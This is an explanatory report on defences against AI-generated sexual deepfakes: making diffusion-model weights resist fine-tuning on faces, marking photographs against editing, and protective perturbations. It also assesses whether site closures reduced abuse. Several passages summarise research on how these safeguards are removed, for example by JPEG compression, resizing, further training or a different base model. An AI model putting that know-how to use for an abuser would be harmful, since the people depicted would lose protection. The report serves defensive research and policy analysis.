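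Both losses are the usual squared error in predicting the noise, one on ordinary pictures and the other on pictures of the forbidden subject. $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer releases, and $\phi$ for the numbers the fine-tuner changes, such as the two thin matrices of a LoRA. The fine-tuner picks the $\phi^*$ that minimizes the error on the subject. The developer picks $\theta$ so that even this minimum error is large, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this gets relative to quality on ordinary pictures. IMMA uses only the second term. It changes only the cross-attention layers, on the intuition that they are important for combining the subject with the picture.

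Each round of IMMA's training starts with two batches of pictures of the subject. The simulated fine-tuner takes one training step on the first batch. It continues from where it stopped in the previous round, because a complete fine-tuning run in every round would take far too long. If it has changed any of the model's own weights, the program copies those changes into the model. The program then measures the error on the second batch and makes the small change to the cross-attention weights that would increase that error fastest, before the next round begins. In one of Zheng and Yeh's tests, the whole procedure took six minutes on a single graphics card.

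The simulated fine-tuner is necessary. When Zheng and Yeh left it out and only increased the model's error on the subject, they damaged the model so much that it produced poor pictures even after fine-tuning on an unrelated object.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a mathematical account of why some starting weights slow a fine-tuner down. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. In a round bowl, every step leads towards the bottom. In a long, narrow valley, the steps zigzag between the walls and make little progress along the floor. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, so a round bowl has $\kappa = 1$. For simple bowl-shaped losses, a standard result says that each well-chosen step multiplies the remaining distance by at most

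$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$$

Training takes up to 23 steps to cover 99 percent of the distance to the minimum when $\kappa = 10$, and up to 230 when $\kappa = 100$. An immunised model should have a high $\kappa$ when trained on the harmful pictures and a low $\kappa$ when trained on anything else.

Whether such weights exist depends on the data. For linear models, the paper relates this to the angle between the main directions of variation in the harmful pictures and those in the original training pictures. This is discouraging for faces, because photographs of one woman vary in pose, lighting and expression, much as photographs of any other woman do. The theory doesn't cover diffusion models, but it is consistent with results from concept erasure, where removing one celebrity from a model often altered its pictures of others.

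### Objects, art styles and nudity

Zheng and Yeh first tested whether immunisation could keep erased objects from coming back. They erased one of ten kinds of object, such as parachutes or churches, from a model and then fine-tuned it to produce that object again. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5 percent of the new pictures without immunisation and 2.2 percent with it.

Immunisation sharply reduced accuracy on the nine kinds of object that should have stayed the same, from 70.6 to 49.3 percent on average. The largest drop came from immunising against garbage trucks, which lowered accuracy on the other nine from 63.8 to 25.5 percent.

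The results for nudity were weaker. After fine-tuning meant to restore nudity, an erased model without immunisation produced about 60 percent less detectable nudity than the original Stable Diffusion. One that was also immunised produced about 80 percent less, so immunisation roughly halved what remained.

Another test is closer to the problem of likeness adapters because it involved teaching the model new things, such as a particular chair or purse. Immunisation reduced resemblance to the object by an average of 37 percent when the fine-tuner used textual inversion, 28 percent with DreamBooth and LoRA, and only 12 percent with full DreamBooth. A person may still be easy to recognise after a 12 percent reduction in resemblance. For faces, Zheng and Yeh show example pictures in which the immunised model fails to reproduce a celebrity, but they give no scores.

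GIFT, by Abdalla and colleagues, is an attempt to get similar resistance with less damage. It reverses the arrangement: the inner step trains the model on ordinary pictures, and the outer step immunises it. There is no simulated fine-tuner, so the protection isn't built around one method of fine-tuning. The outer step minimises

$$L_{\text{immunise}} = -L_{\text{target}} + \beta\sum_{j}\text{MSE}(z_j,\epsilon_j)$$

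where $z_j$ is the activity in layer $j$ when the model processes the forbidden subject, $\epsilon_j$ is random noise with the same average and spread, MSE is the mean squared difference, and $\beta$ is a weight. The second term is there because a model can draw the wrong thing while its inner layers still hold the information needed to draw the right one. Fine-tuning could then recover the subject quickly. Pushing the activity towards noise is meant to destroy that information.

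In tests on 26 objects, models protected with GIFT resisted fine-tuning about as well as those protected with IMMA, or slightly less well, but were much better at learning unrelated objects afterwards. With art styles, fine-tuning produced only noise for about the first half of the run. The model then began to copy its training pictures, but it still couldn't paint a new subject in the forbidden style. If the same thing happened with a person, an abuser would get back something close to the ordinary photographs they started with, which is far less harmful than a new nude picture.

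Nobody seems to have tested whether released weights can be made to resist training on a person's face. Abdalla and colleagues didn't test named faces, but they found that fine-tuning on sexual content produced noise or failed pictures, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. They also warn that quality may suffer when permitted and forbidden subjects look alike, as two faces do.

### Blocking one named person

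*Perturb a Model, Not an Image* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test on faces. Its method, APDM, uses a few photographs of one person to change the model so that fine-tuning fails for that person.

The obvious way to make weights resist training on a person's face is to increase the model's error on photographs of that person while keeping it low on ordinary pictures of people. Lee and colleagues offer a proof that this generally can't work. The proof is less decisive than it sounds because it essentially shows that neither goal can improve further at the point where training settles, which is true of any compromise. Their experiment is more convincing, because the model's ordinary pictures became worse the longer they trained it this way, whatever weight they gave to preserving their quality.

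APDM instead uses pairs of pictures. Each photograph of the protected person goes with a picture of a generic person that the original model generated. For both, the program measures how much larger the changed model's error is than the original model's. Call these differences $r^-$ for the protected person and $r^+$ for the generic one. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^- - r^+)\big)\right]$$

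where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model gets worse at the protected person relative to the generic one. Lee and colleagues add the prior-preservation term from DreamBooth, to keep ordinary people intact.

In each round, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the protected person for several steps. After each step it records the change that would reduce the protective loss, and at the end it applies the sum of those changes to the real model. Simulating more steps lowered the resemblance score that a later attempt at fine-tuning reached, from 0.337 with five steps to 0.138 with 20.

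An unprotected model scored 0.699 on the same test, so the protection was strong. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a newer base model, the score fell from 0.577 to 0.274. The score is based on general visual features rather than face recognition, so it also falls when a picture is badly distorted, as many of these were. This hardly matters to the person protected, because a ruined picture is of little use to an abuser. But the score is an average, so it could be low even if a few pictures were good likenesses.

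Lee and colleagues also asked 25 adults which of four pictures was the hardest to recognise as a given person. The participants chose APDM's picture 86 percent of the time. The other three pictures came from methods that alter photographs. The result compares APDM with those methods but does not show how often people could still recognise the person.

The protection also worked when the fine-tuner used photographs the developer had never seen, with scores between 0.16 and 0.20. It was weaker in one test where the fine-tuner differed slightly from the simulated one, with a score of 0.396 compared with 0.677 for an unprotected model.

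Ordinary pictures became slightly worse, with FID, a measure of picture quality where lower is better, rising from 26.0 to 28.9. The protected model could still learn a particular cat, shoe or pair of glasses about as well as before, but Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it could learn another person. The hardest case would be letting a protected woman's sister train an adapter on her own face.

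Protecting one person took about nine hours on one graphics card. For the 8,243 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified in Civitai's files, that would come to

$$9 \times 8{,}243 \approx 74{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or more than eight years on a single card. A large company could afford it. The real difficulty is fitting thousands of protections into one set of weights without spoiling the model or having one protection undo another. APDM handles one person, and Lee and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work.

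*Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) is a first step towards making released weights resist training on people's faces. The method simulates a separate fine-tuner for each subject, merges the resulting models into one, and then changes the starting weights to increase the merged model's error on every subject. Zheng and Yeh tested it on art styles and objects, in groups of two or three. Across ten groups, resemblance to the subjects after fine-tuning was 20 to 50 percent lower than without protection. Protecting real people could mean covering several thousand subjects, far more than the three in the largest groups tested.

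### Protection in the image encoder

The developer can also modify the part of the model that takes in a photograph for editing. In Stable Diffusion, this is the image encoder, which compresses the photograph before it is edited. *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) retrains only the encoder.

The owner of a photograph sends it to the developer, who returns a copy with a faint mark that people can't see. The developer has trained the encoder to treat any marked photograph as a blank picture:

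$$\min_{\theta}\;\lVert g(f_\theta(x))-x\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert f_\theta(h(x))-f_\theta(x_{\text{black}})\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder that turns the compressed version back into a picture, and $h$ adds the mark. The first term keeps unmarked photographs intact. The second makes the model process a marked photograph as if it were a plain black image. If someone uses this model to undress the woman in a marked photograph, the result is meaningless.

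Zeng and colleagues tested GuardDoor on 200 photographs of celebrities and 200 paintings. An AI judge rated the protection from 0 to 10, based on how much an edit of the protected picture differed from the same edit without protection and how much worse its quality was. GuardDoor scored 9.98. Two tools that alter the picture but not the model scored 5.58 and 6.14. After five kinds of processing meant to remove the mark, GuardDoor scored between 7.2 and 9.6. On faces from another collection, its worst score was 6.3.

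The protection had little effect on other users, since the encoder reproduced unmarked pictures almost as accurately as before. However, the mark is the faint trace that an autoencoder like Stable Diffusion's leaves on any picture it processes. Pictures generated with Stable Diffusion may carry a similar trace, so the protected model might fail to edit its users' own work.

GuardDoor protects photographs against editing. Training an adapter also sends photographs through the encoder, so marked photographs might disrupt training too, but Zeng and colleagues tested only editing. In either case, GuardDoor can protect only photographs that someone has marked.

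Those tests also left the released weights unchanged, but an abuser could change them. In October 2026, Kang and colleagues built a similar encoder and then tried to remove its protection with further training. They tested paintings, not faces. Their score measures how much an edit of a protected painting differs from an edit of the original. The unmodified model scores 0.225, and the protective encoder raised this to 0.751, but the score fell below 0.225 after the first round of further training.

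They then made a second version by simulating long removal attempts during development. It still scored 0.622 after 20 rounds, although a repeat of the experiment gave 0.495. This version was less accurate for all users. Its accuracy in reproducing unmarked pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, so the average squared error was about 3.3 times as large. Kang and colleagues describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

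### How far the tests can be trusted

All these results depend on what the developer simulated or tested. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods simulate training runs that are too short, and proposes a method designed to limit a fine-tuner's progress over a long run. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four methods, including IMMA and the long-run method, and finds that protection often fails when the real fine-tuner differs from the simulated one.

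A developer can't choose who fine-tunes the model after release, so a good score against the simulated fine-tuner is weak evidence about the worst case. Kang and colleagues point out that overstating the protection can itself do harm, because people who rely on a false guarantee are worse off than people who know the protection is fragile. For example, a woman who trusts the guarantee might post photographs she would otherwise have kept private.

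The evidence is thinnest for faces:

| Method | Base model | Tested on real faces? | What the tests of legitimate use covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Example pictures only | Drawing and learning other objects |
| GIFT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | Drawing and learning other objects |
| APDM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | Yes | Ordinary pictures; learning a cat, a shoe and glasses |
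| GuardDoor | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Yes, for editing | Reproducing unmarked pictures |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | No | Reproducing unmarked pictures |

None of these tests measured whether a protected model could still learn the face of somebody who had agreed to it. All of them used base models from 2022. Flux has a different design, so a method that works on Stable Diffusion may need changes to work on Flux.

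### What a delay costs each user

Even a delay could reduce abuse if it makes enough people give up. How much it helps depends on how many people share the work of getting around the protection.

Suppose, as an illustration with an invented slowdown, that immunisation raises the time needed to train a likeness adapter from 15 minutes to 150. Celebrity files on Civitai averaged 433 downloads each. One person would do the extra training and everybody else would use the result, so the added cost per user would be

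$$\frac{(150-15)\times 60 \text{ seconds}}{433}\approx 19 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 20 seconds. That would deter nobody. A boy who wants pictures of one classmate would bear the whole 135 minutes himself, because no one else is likely to have trained a file of her. Resistance to fine-tuning should therefore weigh more on one-off targets than on celebrities, which is the reverse of takedown on a hosting site.

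The delay might also slow uploaders who produce files in bulk. The busiest account in the census by Hawkins and colleagues had posted 975 models. An extra 135 minutes for each model would have added about 91 days of computing.

A delay will probably achieve less than this, because training can run unattended overnight. Someone with only one target may also switch to an editing tool, which needs no training. And the calculation assumes that each trainer has to overcome the protection separately. If one person removes it and publishes the unprotected model, later users can start from that copy with almost no added delay, even when their target is a classmate.

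### Models that are already out

Every base model in the table is available to download without any protection. Immunising a new release doesn't change the older copies on people's computers, and a developer can't recall them. Kang and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can obtain an unprotected version of the parts that the developer changed. This could be true of a new model only ever released in protected form, but it isn't true of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which stayed popular long after its successors came out.

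The other structural limit is that the developer must know whom to protect before releasing the model, because APDM needs photographs of each person. A film star's agent could arrange that, but the scheme would not help a student who becomes a target a year later or anyone who had never heard of it. The developer would also have to keep photographs of people who fear sexual fakes, and a leak would be dangerous.

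Lee and colleagues present their method partly as a way for service providers to meet privacy duties such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This makes sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can add protection for a person whenever she asks. With open weights, a request made after release can only affect the next version.

Immunising a model against sexual content doesn't require a list of people to protect. IMMA and GIFT have both shown some resistance to training on such content, though one shared nudity adapter could still undo it. A developer could also try to stop the model from learning any new face. That would protect people nobody had thought to list, but it would also prevent self-portraits and licensed adapters of actors. None of the face tests described here covered this approach.

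Defenders of immunisation can reply that no safeguard on a new product fixes the old ones, and that people do move to better models. Uploads of celebrity files jumped when Flux came out. If the next popular model resisted training on faces at release, beginners following the usual guides would meet that resistance by default, and older models would gradually look dated. Zheng and Yeh also argue that immunisation is fairer because it puts the burden on the company that releases the model, whereas altering photographs leaves it with potential victims.

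That reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the protected model is good enough for people to prefer it. The more resistant encoder reproduced ordinary pictures noticeably worse, and a model with that flaw might lose users to older models, as Stable Diffusion 2.0 did.

Kang and colleagues note that the techniques that make a protection hard to remove could also lock in a bias, a hidden backdoor or a restriction that users have good reason to undo. This is an objection in principle, because much of the value of an open model comes from people being able to correct it. A developer that wants its model to resist training on a person's face by default therefore has to make that training difficult while leaving other changes easy, in a model that competes with unprotected ones.

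## Can people protect their own photographs from being used in training?

People can alter their own photographs before posting them by adding a protective perturbation, a faint change chosen so that a model trained on the photograph learns the person's face badly. The photograph should still look the same to people who see it.

### A limit on every pixel

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The protective software raises or lowers these numbers slightly. If $x_i$ is the original photograph and $\delta_i$ is the change, she publishes $x_i+\delta_i$, where

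$$\lVert \delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

The left side is the largest change to any single number in the picture. A typical bound of 12/255 lets each number move by at most 12 steps, so a red value of 100 has to stay between 88 and 112. The bound limits the change in each pixel but not how noticeable the overall result is, so small changes across a whole face can add up to visible texture.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, designed such changes for people whose photographs someone might use for DreamBooth training. In simplified form, they try to solve

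$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*,x_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

while keeping every change within the bound. $L$ is the usual error in predicting noise, and $L_{\text{DB}}$ is the DreamBooth loss. This is the same two-level problem as in immunisation, except that the defender adjusts pixels instead of the model's weights. Someone trains a model on the altered photographs, and the software picks changes that make that model as bad as possible at the originals.

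Complete training runs would again take too long, so Le and colleagues alternate between briefly training a stand-in model and altering the photographs. To alter them, they move each pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, and undo any change beyond the allowed limit. Then they train the stand-in on the altered photographs and repeat. In their tests, this process took about five minutes.

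The protection was tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four photographs each of 50 people. The average face match (the ArcFace similarity described earlier) fell from 0.63 without protection to 0.33 with it. The share of generated pictures in which software found no face rose from 7 to 63 percent. The protection was much weaker on a second collection of photographs, where the average match fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

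Le and colleagues also asked 40 people to count how many pictures in each generated set of six showed the right person. The average fell from 3.70 to 1.16, a large drop that still left about one recognisable picture in six.

### From MetaCloak to the methods of 2026

Websites and training programs usually crop, resize or compress photographs, so *MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied random changes of this kind while choosing the perturbation. It also used five stand-in models at different stages of training, so that the perturbation would depend less on any single model. When the training program altered the photographs first, a face detector's average confidence in the generated pictures was 0.90 without protection, 0.88 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.43 with MetaCloak.

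MetaCloak also worked against a commercial training service, but less well when the service used LoRA. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, retested nine earlier methods with LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5. MetaCloak lowered the face match only from 0.45 to 0.34, and Anti-DreamBooth did about the same. Results for one method can vary a lot with the test. Le and colleagues had reported a much larger drop for Anti-DreamBooth with LoRA, from 0.52 to 0.23, using a different base model and photographs.

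Park and colleagues' own method, PDM, tries to make every photograph teach the model the same mistake. Let $r$ be the model's error on an altered photograph, that is, its guess of the noise minus the true noise. Earlier methods often make $r$ as large as possible in any direction, so the errors from different photographs may have little in common. PDM instead increases

$$\frac{\langle r,\,r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

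which is the part of the error that points in one fixed direction, $r_t$. The direction comes from the model's average error on a target picture, and it is the same for all photographs.

The direction of the error mattered more than its size. Park and colleagues multiplied the face match by the share of pictures containing a face, so a lower score means better protection. Unprotected photographs scored 0.406. Increasing the error in no particular direction lowered the score to 0.346, while increasing it along $r_t$ lowered the score to 0.069, even though the total error was smaller.

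PDM is also fast. Park and colleagues trained a small network once to produce these changes. The network takes about one second per photograph on a consumer graphics card, whereas MetaCloak took nearly 28 minutes.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Location Matters*, alter only 5 percent of the pixels, which makes the change harder to see. Their method, SEAL, targets the encoder that compresses a photograph before training. The encoder gives an average and a variance for each number in the compressed picture, and SEAL looks for the pixels that increase the variance most when altered. This choice is essential to the protection, since the face match was 0.68 with randomly chosen pixels instead of 0.07.

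In this table, the first figure in each pair is for unprotected photographs:

| Method | Test by | Base model and training | Face match | No face found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | Le and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DreamBooth | 0.63 → 0.33 | 7% → 63% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA | 0.45 → 0.33 | 2.5% → 5% |
| MetaCloak | Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA | 0.45 → 0.34 | 2.5% → 3.4% |
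| PDM | Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA | 0.45 → 0.11 | 2.5% → 39% |
| SEAL | Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DreamBooth | 0.67 → 0.11 | 1% → 93% |

SEAL looks like the strongest method here, but its result depends on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues prompted the same trained models for a "dslr portrait", software failed to find a face in only 33 percent of the pictures, though the match was still low, at 0.15.

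### Compression, resizing and newer models

SEAL's protection almost disappears when someone compresses or shrinks the photograph. Ordinary JPEG compression returned the face match score to 0.66, and halving the picture's size returned it to 0.67, the same as with no protection. If a social network compresses uploads, a photograph could lose this protection before anyone tries to misuse it.

PDM withstands compression and resizing better because Park and colleagues simulated both while training it. Its combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.12 after compression and 0.18 after resizing, still far below the score of about 0.42 for unprotected photographs. With Anti-DreamBooth, light compression raised the face match from 0.33 to 0.49. Le and colleagues call Anti-DreamBooth reasonably robust, partly because the generated pictures still had visible flaws, but a woman's classmates may still recognise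 her in a flawed picture.

Tang and Bharati (2026) are more hopeful in *PREEMPT*, concluding that routine processing is "generally insufficient to invalidate" existing protections. But they tested this by measuring how much a protected picture still differed from the original after compression, without training a model on it. A perturbation can remain measurable after compression but no longer disturb training, as seems to have happened with SEAL.

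Protection made for one base model can also fail on a newer one. SDXL, from 2023, has a different encoder from earlier Stable Diffusion models. When Park and colleagues trained it on photographs protected for version 1.5, the combined score was 0.46 with PDM and 0.66 without protection. The five older methods in that test gave no protection. SEAL did somewhat better at hiding faces on SDXL, with no face found in 69 percent of pictures, but the match on the remaining faces was 0.56.

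None of these training tests used Flux. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026), a paper on imitating artists' styles, warns that protections are hard to transfer from older model designs to the newer kind that Flux uses. People can't update the protection on a photograph that others have already downloaded, so protection added today would have to work on future models.

Independent tests have also found such protections removable, including one of portrait protections by Sun (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*

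### Editing from one photograph

Protection against training does not necessarily help against reference-image editing. In training, the model's weights change over many steps, and the perturbation has to stay effective throughout. An editing tool has fixed weights and uses the photograph as input when it makes the new picture. Many such tools use a separate network to extract the face, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL has no effect on some of these.

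In *RotGuard*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven protections, including their own, against DreamBooth and eight methods that work from a reference picture. RotGuard disrupts how the network combines facial features with the picture it is generating. It lowered the face match from 0.600 to 0.166 against one reference-image method, but only from 0.659 to 0.503 against a newer one whose design is closer to Flux's.

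RotGuard did very little against training with DreamBooth, where the match score fell from 0.636 to 0.574. IDGuardian, an earlier tool intended to protect against both training and editing, lowered it to 0.541. On this evidence, people can't rely on one perturbation to protect their photographs from both adapters and editing tools.

### Protecting 90 percent of the photographs

Even a perfect perturbation protects only the photographs that carry it. Suppose a woman has $N$ photographs online and protects a share $p$ of them. The number left unprotected is

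$$N(1-p)=200\times(1-0.9)=20$$

if she has 200 and protects 90 percent. About 20 photographs are enough to train a likeness adapter, so 180 protected pictures may make no difference. To leave fewer than $k$ usable photographs, she has to protect more than

$$p=1-\frac{k}{N}$$

If 20 unprotected photographs are enough to fine-tune a model to reproduce a person, someone with 1,000 photographs online would have to protect at least 981 of them, or 98 percent, to leave fewer than 20 unprotected. Anti-DreamBooth used only four photographs of each person to train the models in its tests. If four are enough, someone with 200 photographs online would have to protect at least 197.

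This assumes that whoever trains the adapter ends up with the unprotected pictures. Someone who collected 20 of the 200 at random would get about two unprotected ones, and the rest might still spoil the training. Le and colleagues tested such mixtures, always with four photographs in total:

| Protected photographs | Unprotected photographs | Face match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 |
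| 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.63 |

When only half the photographs were protected, the protection lost two thirds of its benefit. In a similar test, SEAL was less affected by mixing protected and unprotected photographs. Software found no face in 69 percent of the generated pictures when half the photographs were protected, and in 33 percent when only a quarter were.

A person's unprotected photographs tend to be grouped together, in albums from before she started using protective software or on pages she doesn't control. Friends post party pictures, schools publish team photographs and employers put portraits on their websites. If she knows about these pictures, she can ask whoever posted them to use the software or take them down.

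Adding a perturbation to a photograph today does not protect copies that other people have already saved. A former partner may have hundreds of originals on his phone, and a classmate can take new photographs.

### Useful friction or false assurance?

Qiwei and colleagues argue for perturbations despite these weaknesses. They address the objection that promoting these tools gives victims false hope, because the tools are brittle and nobody can protect every photograph on the internet. They concede that no tool will protect perfectly, but say the purpose is to make misuse harder. If getting past a protection takes knowledge, it may stop teenagers and former partners, who they say account for much of the harassment.

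That argument depends on a casual abuser encountering the protection. If a website's compression has already weakened it, he needs no special knowledge to get past it. He may also have his own photographs of the person, or use an editing app that the perturbation doesn't affect. The tools probably work better against strangers, who have to rely on public photographs. They probably help most when someone has few pictures online and protects each one from the start.

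Kang and colleagues object, as Zheng and Yeh do, that perturbations leave the work of protection mainly to users. The people most at risk would have to learn about a perturbation tool, run it on every photograph and persuade their friends to do the same. Others might then blame victims for not using it, as they sometimes blame victims for posting photographs at all.

Using PDM on a new photograph takes a second and may well spoil a simple attempt at training, so there is good reason to make it available. But it would be wrong to tell users that their photographs are now safe, especially as most tests cover only a few older base models.

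### Protection by default

A social network could relieve users of much of the burden by protecting every upload automatically. This would cover pictures that friends post on the same site, and the network could add the perturbation after compressing the images. Le and colleagues hoped in 2023 that all social media would adopt their system, with support from lawmakers.

There is no clear evidence that any platform or phone maker applies such protection by default. MetaCloak's lead author did the work as an intern at Samsung Research America, but the paper reports no use in a product.

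Speed is no longer the main obstacle. At PDM's rate of 1.04 seconds per photograph, a platform with an invented 100 million uploads a day would need

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000\times1.04}{86{,}400}\approx1{,}200$$

graphics cards running around the clock, which a large company could afford. But it would have to alter everyone's pictures slightly, including those of people who never asked for it. It would also have to keep updating the method as new base models appear, without being able to fix the copies that people had already saved.

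## Has any intervention been shown to reduce abuse?

Even if a social network protected every upload, someone would still need to check whether fewer people ended up in sexual images. Nobody seems to have shown such a reduction for any measure against AI-made intimate images. The closest evidence comes from X's restrictions on Grok, but the fall in sexual images was visible only on Grok's public account. There is better evidence from website closures about where people go next, because a few researchers have counted activity elsewhere.

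### What counts as less abuse?

People who call a ban a success may mean very different things by it. They may have counted files, effort, images or victims, and each count has its own blind spots:

| Outcome | What people can count | What distorts the count |
|---|---|---|
| Files available | Adapters and models on public hosts | Uploaders hide names, and private copies leave no trace |
| Effort needed | Price, time, search ranking, how many apps refuse | Testers may be more skilled than ordinary users, or less |
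| Images made | Logs of hosted services, visits to undressing sites | Nobody logs images made at home, and a visit isn't an image |
| Images spread | Posts and views on public sites | Group chats are invisible, and a closed site takes its data with it |
| People harmed | Surveys, reports to platforms and police | Many victims never find out, and many others don't report |

These outcomes can change independently. One picture shared throughout a girl's school may do more harm than a thousand that never leave someone's hard drive.

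Reports from victims are especially hard to interpret. The number of reports $R$ is roughly

$$R = N \times d \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of people depicted, $d$ is the share who find out, and $q$ is the share of those who report it. Suppose a new law cuts $N$ by 20 percent but also makes reporting easier, so that $q$ rises from 10 to 15 percent. Reports then go up by 20 percent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2) while abuse goes down. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process could easily have this effect. People's willingness to report also depends on how platforms treat them. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) points out that the same company hosts the abuse, controls the evidence and decides whether to remove it.

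The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that large platforms report the child abuse material they discover without systematically trying to determine whether AI produced it. A rise in the official count of AI images may therefore reflect only more careful sorting.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask people directly. Fortune (2026) cites research by Thorn, the child-safety nonprofit, in which one in 17 young people had personally experienced this kind of abuse. Surveys still miss anyone who doesn't know about the pictures, and a single survey can't show whether abuse has changed. Asking similar people the same question before and after an intervention would be more useful than most of the counts in the table.

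### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was a website for sexual deepfake videos, mostly of famous women, with forums where people bought and sold custom ones. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its own deepfake community. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to a study quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

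MrDeepFakes, a site for deepfake pornography, closed in early May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. CBS News reported that the notice also ruled out a relaunch. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, on 28 April.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is the most careful attempt to measure what happened after the vote and the closure. It treats the two as one event and counts weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. The sites are 4chan and two that the paper doesn't name, called Forum A and Site B here.

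A simple before-and-after count would mislead, since a whole site may be growing. The researchers therefore compared each section for fakes with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site. If $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the fakes section in week $t$ and $Y_{jt}$ the number in another section $j$, they chose weights $w_j$ that add up to 1 and made the gap

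$$Y_t-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}$$

as small as possible before 28 April. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the effect. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they ran the same calculation on each ordinary section and ranked them all by how badly the match broke down.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
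| Forum A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Forum A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

The 4chan gap is about a third of that section's average weekly traffic. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and classed 86 percent as requests for AI-made or AI-altered sexual images, mostly of people who seemed to be private individuals. Users described these people as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

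The researchers conclude that the pressure moved activity around instead of suppressing it. They are surely right that posting on these three sites did not fall, but it is much less clear that the closure caused the rise.

On Forum A, the gap began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to a British deadline for websites on 16 March. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its "after" period starts three days into a recovery. With only ten sections to compare, the best possible ranking is 1 out of 10, which chance alone would produce one time in ten.

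The size of the increase is a stronger reason to doubt that displacement explains it. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts with media over its lifetime, or about 130 a week if it ran for seven years. If every contributor had moved to Forum A and kept posting at that average rate, they would account for only about a fifth of the 737 extra posts a week there. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last year, and videos and forum posts aren't directly comparable, but most of the growth probably came from somewhere else.

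Better AI tools are the most obvious possible explanation for the gap. They make fakes easier to produce but don't affect posting in a section of ordinary amateur photographs, so they would create this kind of gap with or without a closure. A synthetic control built from other pornography can't correct for that. The study therefore can't rule out that the closure slightly reduced posting while better tools increased it enough to hide the effect.

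The study also counted posts rather than views. The site that disappeared had been easy to find and had drawn billions of views, and some of its viewers may have given up when it went. The researchers think their figures understate total engagement because requests also rose, but a rise in requests doesn't show that views rose. The data end well before May 2026, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty began, so they can't show its effect.

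4chan's requests section has since closed too, in May 2026. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) cites monitoring in which the section's daily activity nearly tripled from 2025 to 2026 before the closure. No comparable study of that closure seems to exist yet.

### Seized domains

Prosecutors can also seize a site's domain name. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of two domains under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2026 (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). French police had arrested a suspected administrator, and TechSpot reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 4 million views a month.

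On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney seized 12 more domains, whose sites sold or published sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. The office called this the largest known seizure of its kind and promised to watch for the sites under new addresses (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). One woman's complaint started the case. Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the seizure (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026), and the District Attorney acknowledged that many other sites were still running.

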